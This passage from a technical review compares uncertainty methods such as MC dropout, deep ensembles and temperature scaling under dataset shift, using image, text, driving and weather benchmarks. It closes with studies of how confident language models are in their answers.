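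Averaging therefore always improves on the typical pass. But each pass of MC dropout runs a network with some units missing, which may predict worse than a complete network trained without dropout. On ImageNet, that loss may have exceeded the gain from averaging. A poorly chosen dropout rate could be the cause, since ImageNet was the only dataset without tuning.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested models on inputs from outside the training classes. They trained a text classifier on newsgroup messages from ten of twenty topics, then tested it on messages from the other ten. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar topics. In a test on bacterial DNA sequences, they mixed ten familiar classes with 60 unfamiliar ones. The ensemble again did best, followed by MC dropout and then temperature scaling. Even so, fewer than 65% of the answers the ensemble gave with at least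 0.9 confidence were correct.

The methods ranked differently on rotated and shifted handwritten digits. SVI had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but the best Brier score under heavy shift. But it was hard to train on larger problems, and it did so poorly on Criteo that Ovadia and colleagues left it out of their main comparison there. They warn that the ranking on digits does not carry over to other datasets.

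### How far the advantage of ensembles extends

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this protocol with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, using four passes for MC dropout and four networks for the ensemble. The results are averages over five random seeds. The table's last column gives the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | ECE, clean | Accuracy, level 5 | ECE, level 5 | AUROC for house numbers |
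|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| MC dropout | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.924 |

At level 5 the three methods were almost equally accurate, so the differences in ECE come mostly from differences in confidence. If the predictions were overconfident throughout, average confidence was about 0.88 for the single network, 0.83 for MC dropout and 0.78 for the ensemble. MC dropout achieved about 60% of the ensemble's reduction in ECE. All three methods remained badly overconfident, and MC dropout did not help detect the house numbers.

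An ensemble's advantage might come simply from having more weights than a single network. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, but accuracy and calibration did not improve at medium and high levels of corruption. Abe and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. On CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of its test set, one wider network had almost the same Brier score as an ensemble of four smaller ones. They also found that, across many architectures, an ensemble did about as well under shift as a single network with the same performance on familiar data.

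The two results conflict less than they seem to. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, whereas the ensemble of Ovadia and colleagues had ten times as many weights as a single network. Neither group disputes that an ensemble beats its own members. Abe and colleagues do weaken one explanation for the benefit, that members disagree more on shifted inputs because the training data constrain them less there. They compared familiar and shifted inputs on which the individual networks were equally unsure on average, and found nearly the same disagreement on both. They report similar results for MC dropout. Most of their main analysis uses new photographs, and the results for corrupted ones are mainly in an appendix.

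MC dropout is sometimes better calibrated than an ensemble. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compares ensembles with ten-pass MC dropout on two detectors of heart murmurs, using recordings with four types of added noise. The ensemble had the lower mean ECE for one detector (0.314 against 0.328), and MC dropout had the lower mean ECE for the other (0.210 against 0.222). Each ranking held for every type and severity of noise, so the better method depended on the network. Both differences were small compared with the remaining calibration error.

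### Newer architectures

Choosing a better network can also improve confidence estimates under shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Calibration generally worsened as corruption increased, but more slowly in Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, two then-new families that do not rely on convolutions. This remained true after temperature scaling. In most families, the larger networks had a somewhat higher ECE on clean photographs, but their calibration held up better under corruption.

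From this comparison, Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture matters more for calibration than size or pretraining. In one convolutional network, the ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 0.0185 when the number of pretraining images rose from 1.3 million to 300 million. They also found that the families with the best calibration on clean photographs usually had the best calibration on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues had found no such link when comparing uncertainty methods.

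Differences this small depend on how ECE is measured. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins and about 40,000 photographs, or 400 per bin. If a perfectly calibrated network is right half the time in every bin, the measured accuracy of a bin will typically differ from the true value by about 0.02 by chance, so the network's measured ECE will be about 0.02 instead of zero. At an accuracy of 95%, it would be only about 0.009. They also showed that changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration. The effect is too small to explain an ECE of 0.2 or 0.3 under heavy corruption, but it can change which of two good networks looks better calibrated.

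In 2025, Hekler and colleagues tested whether the trend had continued. On ImageNet-C, with 19 corruptions at five levels of severity, the ECE of three older networks rose with severity as usual, but that of the newer ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT fell. The newer networks were underconfident on clean photographs, and corruption partly offset this by reducing their accuracy more than their confidence. For example, if accuracy falls from 86% to 60% while average confidence falls from 77% to 60%, the gap between them disappears.

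When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions and applied 15 kinds of corruption, expected calibration error (ECE) rose with the error rate in every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the robustness seen on ImageNet to training, especially extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than to architecture. They did not vary pretraining separately, so the cause remains open. Still, their result shows that good calibration on corrupted ImageNet photographs may not carry over to medical images.

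### A temperature fitted on clean data

Temperature scaling reduced ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 but increased it on Criteo. The direction of the adjustment can explain both results. A temperature τ chosen on clean data lowers every confidence if it is above 1 and raises every confidence if it is below 1, and that direction stays the same after a shift.

If the network is overconfident on clean data, the fitted τ is normally above 1, which lowers confidence. This also helps when a shift makes the network more overconfident, though a single value fitted on clean data seldom lowers confidence enough. If the network is underconfident on clean data, τ is normally below 1, and scaling raises confidence, adding to any overconfidence that the shift causes. A τ below 1 would explain the harm on Criteo.

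Ferdous, for example, fitted a temperature of 0.50 on clean pictures for the small model that named foods in photographs. This cut the ECE on clean pictures from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it on the darkest pictures from 0.650 to 0.756. The model's confidence was about 0.90 on clean pictures, where it was right 99% of the time, and 0.87 on the darkest, where it was right 22% of the time. If we treat these confidences as two-class probabilities, a temperature of 0.50 raises both to about 0.98 or 0.99. That nearly matches the accuracy on clean pictures but exceeds the accuracy on the darkest by about 0.76. Each condition had only about 100 pictures, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the sample size.

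EVA, one of the underconfident networks in Hekler and colleagues' study, followed the same pattern. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at corruption level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. On clean photographs, however, the method reduced the ECE of ConvNeXt, which was similarly underconfident, from 0.094 to 0.016. A fitted τ below 1 is thus one warning sign that an engineer can see before any shift occurs.

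A τ above 1 is safer but may still not be enough. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-100-C, ordinary temperature scaling often did better than no adjustment but got much worse under severe corruption, especially noise. ECE rose with severity for every method compared, including the paper's own.

### Sixteen encoders for satellite images

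In a 2026 study, Lehmann and colleagues used graded corruption to test a common setup for large pretrained networks. In this setup, engineers leave the encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, unchanged and train only a small classifier on top. They compared 16 such frozen encoders: eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven pretrained on general photographs, and a baseline with random filters. For each encoder, they trained a linear classifier on each of four datasets of satellite and aerial images, such as pictures of different types of land use.

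They then added cloud and shadow, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, each at five levels of severity. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| | Clean | Cloud, level 3 | Cloud, level 5 | Noise, level 3 | Blur, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, satellite encoders | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| ECE, general encoders | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy, all 16 | 84% | 34% | 15% | 15% | 66% |

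On clean images the two groups had almost the same accuracy and ECE. Under every corruption at every level, the satellite encoders had the higher average ECE, and the calibration errors were nearly all toward overconfidence. ECE on clean images was also little help in choosing an encoder, since its rank correlation with ECE under level-3 cloud was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Minderer and colleagues had found much more agreement between clean and shifted rankings. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but the correlation weakened with severity for all three corruptions.

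Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' features change too little when the image deteriorates. On a measure of similarity between clean and corrupted features, where 1 means their arrangement is unchanged, the satellite encoders averaged about 0.82 and the general ones 0.61. If the features hardly change, the classifier's confidence is unlikely to fall much. One encoder, Panopticon, is an exception. Its features were stable, but it made the fewest confident errors of the kind they examined. The groups also differ in architecture, size and the image distortions used during pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of satellite data.

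#### Three remedies

Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature for each encoder and dataset on 400 clean images. Under level-3 cloud, temperature scaling raised average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general encoders. Some individual encoders changed more, with ECE falling by 0.066 for Prithvi, a satellite encoder, and rising by 0.069 for Swin-Tiny, a general one. Scaling made ECE worse for ten of the 16 encoders, which would be expected if many of the fitted temperatures were below 1.

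Ensembles of five classifiers helped more, but unevenly. Under level-3 cloud, they lowered average ECE by about 0.04 for the satellite encoders and by less than 0.01 for the general ones. For Prithvi, the ensemble reduced ECE by 0.026 at level 3 but increased it by 0.027 at level 5. All five classifiers received the same features from one encoder, so these were not full deep ensembles. If the encoder produces misleading features for a cloudy image, every member receives them. Lehmann and colleagues also trained the ensemble members with a different optimizer from the single classifier, so averaging may not explain all of the difference.

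The third remedy replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process. This roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud, with similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. A user who expected mostly cloudy images might accept that tradeoff, but one with mostly clear images would get worse probabilities most of the time. The Gaussian process also needed careful tuning and took more computation to train. The study did not include MC dropout.

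#### Abstaining from uncertain answers

Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether wrong answers still tended to have low confidence. They discarded the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence and measured the accuracy of the rest. The resulting improvement in accuracy shrank to about zero as severity increased, and for a few encoders the remaining answers were slightly less accurate than the full set.

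A second measure considers every possible cutoff and equals zero when all wrong answers have lower confidence than all right ones. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under level-3 cloud and 0.201 at level 5. Accuracy at level 5 was 15%, so discarding a tenth of the answers could not have made the rest reliable even with a perfect ranking. The level-3 result is more informative because about a third of the answers were right, so separating them from the wrong ones would have helped a lot.

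Minderer and colleagues compared two networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. When a system could abstain for a fixed penalty, the more accurate network incurred a lower total penalty at abstention rates up to 70%. An improvement in calibration this small is therefore not always worth a loss of accuracy.

### What synthetic corruption can and cannot show

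The clean and corrupted test sets contain the same images with the same labels, so a change in ECE must come from the corruption. Testing at several levels of corruption also reveals failures that a single level would miss, such as an ensemble that helps under moderate cloud but hurts under complete cover.

Keeping the original labels becomes harder to justify at the highest levels of corruption. Lehmann and colleagues' level-5 cloud covers the whole image. Where it is opaque, as in the thickest simulated fog, the model should have low confidence, and no score computed from the image could rank its answers well. Abstention fails at that level partly because of the test's design, though the high confidence is still a fault in the model.

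Lehmann and colleagues adjusted the opacity of the clouds and the strength of the noise to each dataset or sensor, so severity level 3 means comparable damage within a dataset but not the same physical conditions across datasets. More damage also does not always lower accuracy. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models and found that mild corruption could raise accuracy while making the probabilities less trustworthy. They selected questions on which corruption changed the models' answers, so the result does not show how often this happens.

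For recent models, the standard corruptions may no longer be a shift. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that large collections of web images already contain blur, noise and compression damage, so a model trained on one may do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen similar images. They created six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and found much lower accuracy and larger differences between models. They didn't measure calibration, so the models' confidence on these distortions is still untested. Their argument also applies less directly to the ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT networks of Hekler and colleagues, which were trained on a large version of ImageNet rather than an unfiltered web collection.

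The averages over corruption types give each type equal weight, regardless of how often it occurs in practice. A vehicle's camera may encounter fog far more often than frosted glass, but a method that handles fog badly could still have a good average if it handles noise well. The benchmarks also keep class proportions fixed, although a change in the mix of inputs alone can make a calibrated model overconfident.

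## Tests on shifts that occur in practice

In practice, data seldom change in only one way. Images from a new wildlife camera may differ in background, lighting and species, and a new hospital has different scanners and patients. To study such shifts, researchers train a network on data from some places, times or people and test it on labelled data from others. These tests are more realistic than those that simulate fog or noise, but they rarely show which change caused a network to fail.

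### Shifts between software projects

Natural shifts vary greatly in size. In *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, Li, Chen and Yang (2021) measured three kinds of shift in seven Java projects: newer versions, different projects and different authors. One of their networks predicted the name of a method (a named block of code) from its contents, and another filled in missing code.

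The naming network's accuracy changed little over seven years of updates. It was trained on versions released around November 2013, and was right 30.0% of the time on validation data and 29.1% on versions from February 2021. Most files in a project stay the same between releases, as Li and colleagues point out, so the later test sets may partly repeat the training code.

Moving to another project could reduce accuracy much more. Accuracy fell from 55.0% to 28.4% for one pair of projects and from 47.4% to 20.1% for another, but only from 28.5% to 27.3% for a third. When the author changed within one project, accuracy stayed at about 45% for one new author but fell to 23% for another.

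The code-completion network lost at most 23% of its original accuracy, compared with 58% for the naming network. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that simple architectures are more robust. However, the two networks also had different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

MC dropout also requires a network with dropout layers. The naming network has one, with a rate of 0.5. The completion network consists of an embedding layer and one fully connected layer, with no dropout listed. Repeated passes through a network without dropout give identical outputs, so the spread is zero however unfamiliar the code is. To use MC dropout on such a network, an engineer would first have to add dropout and retrain it. Li and colleagues conclude that all the existing uncertainty methods they tested had limitations on program data.

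### The WILDS evaluation

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) used six of them in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* to compare a single ordinary network with MC dropout, deep ensembles and several other Bayesian methods. They also built ensembles in which every member was a Bayesian approximation, such as a network with MC dropout. The networks are modest by current standards, and those for five of the six datasets started from pretrained weights.

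Seligmann and colleagues removed the absolute value from the ECE to separate overconfidence from underconfidence. The resulting signed ECE is overall accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means that the model is overconfident on balance. Lehmann and colleagues computed the same difference with the opposite sign. Overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others in the signed ECE, so Seligmann and colleagues also report the ordinary ECE. The two usually had nearly the same magnitude.

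The table shows the signed ECE on the shifted test data of the five classification tasks. Each MC dropout prediction averaged ten passes.

| Task and shift | Accuracy of single network | Single network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | Ensemble of dropout networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new camera sites | 71% | −0.140 | −0.138 | −0.015 | −0.008 |
| Land use from satellite images, other years | 52% | −0.353 | −0.349 | −0.128 | −0.122 |
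| Treatments given to cells, new laboratory batches | 8% | −0.262 | −0.288 | −0.061 | −0.073 |
| Star ratings of reviews, new reviewers | 66% | −0.067 | −0.019 | −0.058 | −0.012 |
| Toxic comments, least accurate demographic group | 42% | −0.353 | −0.417 | −0.349 | −0.412 |

Every entry is negative, which again indicates overconfidence. On the three image tasks, MC dropout hardly changed overconfidence or made it slightly worse, whereas deep ensembles reduced it by 64% to 89%. Ovadia and colleagues had found a much larger benefit from MC dropout on artificially corrupted photographs. But they trained their networks from scratch and used 128 passes, so the type of shift may not explain the difference.

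Most of the overconfidence was present before the shift. On familiar data, the single network's signed ECE was −0.104 for animals, −0.232 for cells and −0.049 for star ratings. At the new camera sites, its accuracy fell from 81% to 71%, while its average confidence fell less, from about 92% to 85%.

Averages also hid larger failures. In the region where the land-use network was least accurate, only 31% of its predictions were correct and its signed ECE was −0.526. MC dropout barely changed the signed ECE, at −0.520, while the ensemble brought it closer to zero, at −0.271.

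#### Different results on text

The ranking changed on the two text tasks, where ensembles of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, barely improved on the single network. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members stayed too similar because they all started from the same pretrained weights. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the image ensembles worked well even though their members also shared pretrained weights, apart from a new final layer.

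MC dropout reduced overconfidence on star ratings by about 70%. Dropout in the last layer alone did not help (signed ECE of −0.069). Ovadia and colleagues had also found little benefit from last-layer dropout on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

In the test on toxic comments, MC dropout had a slightly lower ECE than the single network over all comments (0.007 against 0.012), but it was more overconfident for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy. Average confidence for that group fell by 3 points, from about 77% to 74%, while accuracy fell by 9 points, from 42% to 33%. Reducing the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.01 recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the network was still overconfident, with a signed ECE of −0.374. Choosing a group for its low accuracy makes overconfidence more likely to appear, though this applies to every method compared.

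On the same task, an ensemble of SWAG networks was underconfident overall but overconfident on its least accurate group of comments. SWAG builds a Gaussian distribution over a network's weights from snapshots taken late in training. The ensemble was right on 90% of all comments with an average confidence of about 72%, and right on 43% of that group with an average confidence of about 61%. Raising or lowering every confidence together would shrink one of these 18-point gaps and widen the other.

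#### Estimating wealth from satellite images

The sixth task was to predict a number, an index of household wealth in parts of Africa, from satellite images. For this task, calibration means that a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. Seligmann and colleagues averaged the difference between actual and intended coverage over ten levels. On the shifted data, this average was −0.382 for the single network, −0.316 for MC dropout and −0.283 for the deep ensemble, so all three gave intervals that were too narrow.

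Much of this came from the model's noise level. Seligmann and colleagues fixed its standard deviation at 0.1, the value the single network reached when it learned the noise level. But the single network's root-mean-square error on the shifted data was about 0.52. If the errors are Gaussian, a nominal 95% interval based on 0.1 contains the true value only about 30% of the time. MC dropout widens the interval by adding the spread across passes, but that spread was much too small to make up the difference. The single network also had this problem on familiar data, where its coverage error was −0.348.

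### Slides from another hospital

Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The network has to detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Seligmann and colleagues tested a single network, MC dropout and a simple variational method on this task, and traced much of the loss of accuracy to batch normalization.

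A batch normalization layer rescales a network's internal signals by their mean and variance. During training it computes these from the current batch of images, but at test time it normally uses running averages stored from training. If another hospital's slides have different colours or contrast, the stored averages no longer match the signals they produce. When Seligmann and colleagues used the statistics of each test batch instead, the gap in accuracy between familiar and new slides disappeared. All three methods became much more accurate and better calibrated, and their results varied less between training runs.

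So correcting the mismatch inside the network solved a problem that MC dropout had not. But the correction needs a batch of new images, so it does not work on a single slide image, and a batch of mostly tumour images could give misleading statistics. Seligmann and colleagues left Camelyon17 out of their main comparison because the drop in performance came largely from the batch normalization layers. The dataset is therefore better evidence about batch normalization than about how uncertainty methods rank in medicine.

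### Drawings, bad weather and tattoos

An object detector locates and names the objects in a picture. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) tested three detectors trained on COCO, a large set of ordinary photographs. The test pictures came from COCO-O, which shows everyday objects in bad weather, paintings, cartoons, sketches and tattoos, as well as handmade objects.

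They compared MC dropout with Monte Carlo stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole blocks of layers on each pass. Stochastic depth works only in networks with skip connections, which carry the signal past a block. The table gives results for ordinary photographs and for tattoos. Mean average precision (mAP) runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more objects, places its boxes more accurately and makes fewer false detections.

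| Detector | mAP with MC dropout | Entropy with MC dropout | Rise in entropy, MC dropout | Rise in entropy, layer skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 to 0.064 | 0.796 to 1.569 | 97% | 113% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 to 0.156 | 0.0092 to 0.0112 | 22% | 21% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 to 0.137 | 0.0936 to 0.1247 | 33% | 33% |

Entropy rose as accuracy fell sharply, as it should, but it did not track accuracy closely. With MC dropout, Faster R-CNN had a lower mAP on sketches than on handmade objects (0.059 against 0.102), yet its entropy was also lower (1.310 against 1.505). In bad weather, RT-DETRx lost 12% of its mAP while its entropy rose by less than 1%. Layer skipping had no clear advantage over MC dropout under shift, with almost the same mAP and a similar rise in entropy.

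Müller and colleagues infer from the small rises in entropy that YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx are overconfident on unfamiliar pictures. They may be right, but the rises are weak evidence. Faster R-CNN divides its probability among the classes with a softmax, whereas the other two make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and their entropy is averaged over all the classes. COCO has 80 classes, and most have probabilities near zero for any one object. If one class's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the others stay at zero, the average entropy rises only from 0.0090 to 0.0125. The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction is also the same at a probability of 0.2 as at 0.8, so it cannot distinguish a doubtful detection from a fairly confident one.

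Müller and colleagues measured calibration only on ordinary photographs, so they did not directly test whether confidence matched accuracy on the shifted pictures. With MC dropout, Faster R-CNN had the worst ECE on the ordinary photographs (0.213, compared with 0.060 for YOLOv8x and 0.088 for RT-DETRx), although its entropy responded most to the shift. They also did not test the detectors without any random layers, so it is unclear whether MC dropout improved the response.

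### Driving in another city

Self-driving vehicles need to estimate the position and size of each object in three dimensions. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors for this task on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. One detector uses camera images, and the other uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

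They first compared an ordinary detector with MC dropout (six passes) and a deep ensemble (six networks) on familiar data. The label error in the table is a version of the ECE that compares confidence with the share of predicted boxes that match a real object. The position error is the average gap between the intended and actual coverage of intervals around an object's centre. It would be 0.5 if the intervals never contained the true position.

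| Method | Label error, camera | Label error, lidar | Position error, camera | Position error, lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 0.086 | 0.155 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| MC dropout | 0.095 | 0.165 | 0.359 | 0.316 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.091 | 0.160 | 0.289 | 0.231 |

MC dropout and the ensemble did slightly worse on labels and much worse on positions. They also reduced accuracy. The camera detector's mAP fell from 0.383 to 0.369 with MC dropout and to 0.332 with the ensemble.

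Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the step that combines the passes. Each pass produces its own set of boxes, and a clustering algorithm must group the boxes that describe the same object. In crowded scenes it often merges neighbouring objects, such as two traffic cones. Doubling the number of passes did not help.

The comparison of positions also favours the ordinary detector, which has an extra output trained to predict the size of its errors. For MC dropout and the ensemble, Beemelmanns and colleagues calculated the uncertainty only from differences between the boxes in a cluster. Gal and Ghahramani's formula for predictive variance also includes the noise variance σ². Without this term, the intervals will be too narrow whenever all the passes make the same mistake.

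For the shift between cities, Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore. They left out MC dropout and ensembles. Calibration on Boston data still reduced the detector's label error in Singapore. The error was 0.101 without calibration and 0.085 with a separate temperature for each class. Isotonic regression, which learns a rising step function from confidence to accuracy, lowered it to 0.051.

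The paper's own method also estimates how closely the detector's internal features for an object resemble those of correctly detected training objects, and adjusts the calibration accordingly. Combined with isotonic regression, it reduced the label error in Singapore to 0.036. It helped little with positions, where the error was 0.084, compared with 0.086 for ordinary temperature scaling. Without a matching result for new scenes in Boston, it is unclear how much of the original error came from the change of city.

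These evaluations all replay recordings that people have labelled, whereas a detector in service usually has no correct answers to compare with its own. Li and colleagues mention a failure in use, a fatal crash in May 2016 in which, they write, an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They report no confidence score, so it is unclear whether the system was overconfident or whether repeated passes would have given a warning.

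### Intervals that are too wide

MC dropout can also make a model underconfident. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) trained small networks on measurements from weather stations and tested them on other stations and other periods. Each network predicted a value and its uncertainty. For MC dropout, *TrustMix* used five passes and a dropout rate of 0.3, and added the variance across passes to the average variance that the network predicted.

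They also tried rescaling, which multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one number fitted on held-out familiar data. This is the counterpart of temperature scaling for numerical predictions. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value and how wide the intervals were. A lower NLL is better, and it can be negative here because it uses probability densities, which can exceed 1.

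| Method | Coverage, familiar | Width, familiar | Coverage, shifted | Width, shifted | NLL, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 97% | 1.04 | 89% | 1.12 | 1.64 |
| Single network, rescaled | 95% | 0.91 | 87% | 0.98 | 2.25 |
| MC dropout | 100% | 2.41 | 99% | 2.77 | 0.60 |
| MC dropout, rescaled | 95% | 1.05 | 93% | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| TrustMix | 94% | 0.72 | 85% | 0.71 | 0.24 |

On shifted data, MC dropout's intervals were about two and a half times as wide as the single network's and contained the true value 99% of the time. MC dropout may have counted some uncertainty twice by adding the predicted variance to the spread across passes. Its wide intervals still gave a better NLL than the single network's, because NLL heavily penalizes large errors outside a narrow interval. On familiar data, the single network had the better NLL, at −0.09 compared with 0.42 for MC dropout.

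Rescaling removed most of the excess width from MC dropout's intervals and brought their coverage on shifted data to 93%, close to the intended 95%. They were then only slightly wider than the single network's. But rescaling made the single network worse under shift. Its intervals were slightly too wide on familiar data, so the fitted factor narrowed them, which does the same harm as a temperature below 1.

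Rescaling had the opposite effect when Ziomek and colleagues trained DistilBERT to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews and tested it on reviews from other sites. The single network's 95% intervals contained 93% of the true ratings on Amazon, so the single fitted factor widened them. On TripAdvisor, this raised coverage from 77% to 85%, whereas MC dropout with five passes and no rescaling raised it only to 80%. On Yelp, rescaling raised coverage from 79% to 85%, and MC dropout raised it to 82%. Rescaling therefore helped more than MC dropout on both sites, though coverage still fell short of 95%.

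Ziomek and colleagues propose TrustMix, which combines the network's prediction with a fallback distribution. By default, the fallback has the mean and variance of the network's predictions on its training data. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the network's prediction counts, and this weight falls as the input's internal features move away from those of the training data. Suppose the network predicts 20 with a standard deviation of 1, the fallback has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, and the weight is 0.5. The combined mean is 15, and the variance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 64 + 0.25 × (20 − 10)² = 57.5, which gives a standard deviation of 7.6.

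Ziomek and colleagues fit the weight on held-out familiar data, some of which is more unusual than the rest. The method needs no unfamiliar examples, but the fallback is an assumption about what happens far from the training data and may be wrong. On the weather data, TrustMix and rescaled MC dropout had similar NLLs under shift. TrustMix's 95% intervals were about 40% narrower but contained the true value only 85% of the time, so rescaled MC dropout would be safer for a user who relies on the stated coverage.

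## Studies of language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies the softmax, so its softmax confidence refers only to the next token. Users usually want to know how much to trust a whole answer, which requires other scores.

### Four kinds of confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The readings in this table are invented.

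| Score | How to obtain it | Reading for "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Offer four lettered options and read the probability of each letter | 0.60 of the 0.96 on all four letters, so 0.63 |
| P(True) | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the token "true" | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage | "90%", so 0.90 |
| Agreement | Ask ten times, drawing each token at random from the model's probabilities | 7 of 10 answers, so 0.70 |

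The first two scores require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. The other two need only its text.

Token probabilities work best when a single token is the whole answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but each has its own probability. They therefore sample several answers, use a second model to reduce each one to a short form, and take the share of answers with the most common form as the confidence.

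### How later training changes calibration

Developers train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then tune it to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning that rewards the answers people prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows the larger model from each of three families. These ECEs cover the probabilities of all four options, so they are not comparable with ECEs for the chosen answer alone.

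| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Across all six models, ECE rose by 0.158 on average. Tuning accounted for 0.131 of this increase, and the chat format, which marks who is speaking, accounted for the rest. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True) and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Moving the answer into the user's message before asking for confidence therefore reduces the error without retraining.

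Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why base models start out well calibrated. If a model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, moving some probability to other answers would lower the training loss. Training should already have made this easy improvement. But the model can make the adjustment only if it can predict, before generating the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

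Their experiments fit this account. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first, which made the answer depend on reasoning they had not yet produced. Tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any format. The argument depends on training with cross-entropy, so it does not apply to training on rewards.

A reward based only on whether answers are correct ignores the model's confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), this reward produced the most overconfident models, while two rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated ones. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the average Brier penalty is 0.24 at a stated confidence of 0.60 but 0.39 at 0.99. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also reports that reinforcement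 learning on automatically checked answers made models more overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that standard tests can encourage overconfidence too, because most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

### Stated confidence in recent models

Tuned models can still state useful confidences. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and calculated the Brier score of each model's confidence in its chosen answer. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at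 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four question categories, so tuning does not always make models overconfident.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, running each question three times. The models received either the relevant documents alone or a whole collection in which they had to find them. This resembles covariate shift, since the evidence and the right answer stay the same while the rest of the input changes. The averages below combine all answers that included a numerical confidence.

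| Model | Documents | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Whole collection | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant only | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Whole collection | 88.2% | 80.5% |

Both models' confidence fell less than their accuracy did. However, the automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the true overconfidence is probably smaller than measured. More than half of Claude Fable 5's answers from the whole collection also came after its search budget had run out.

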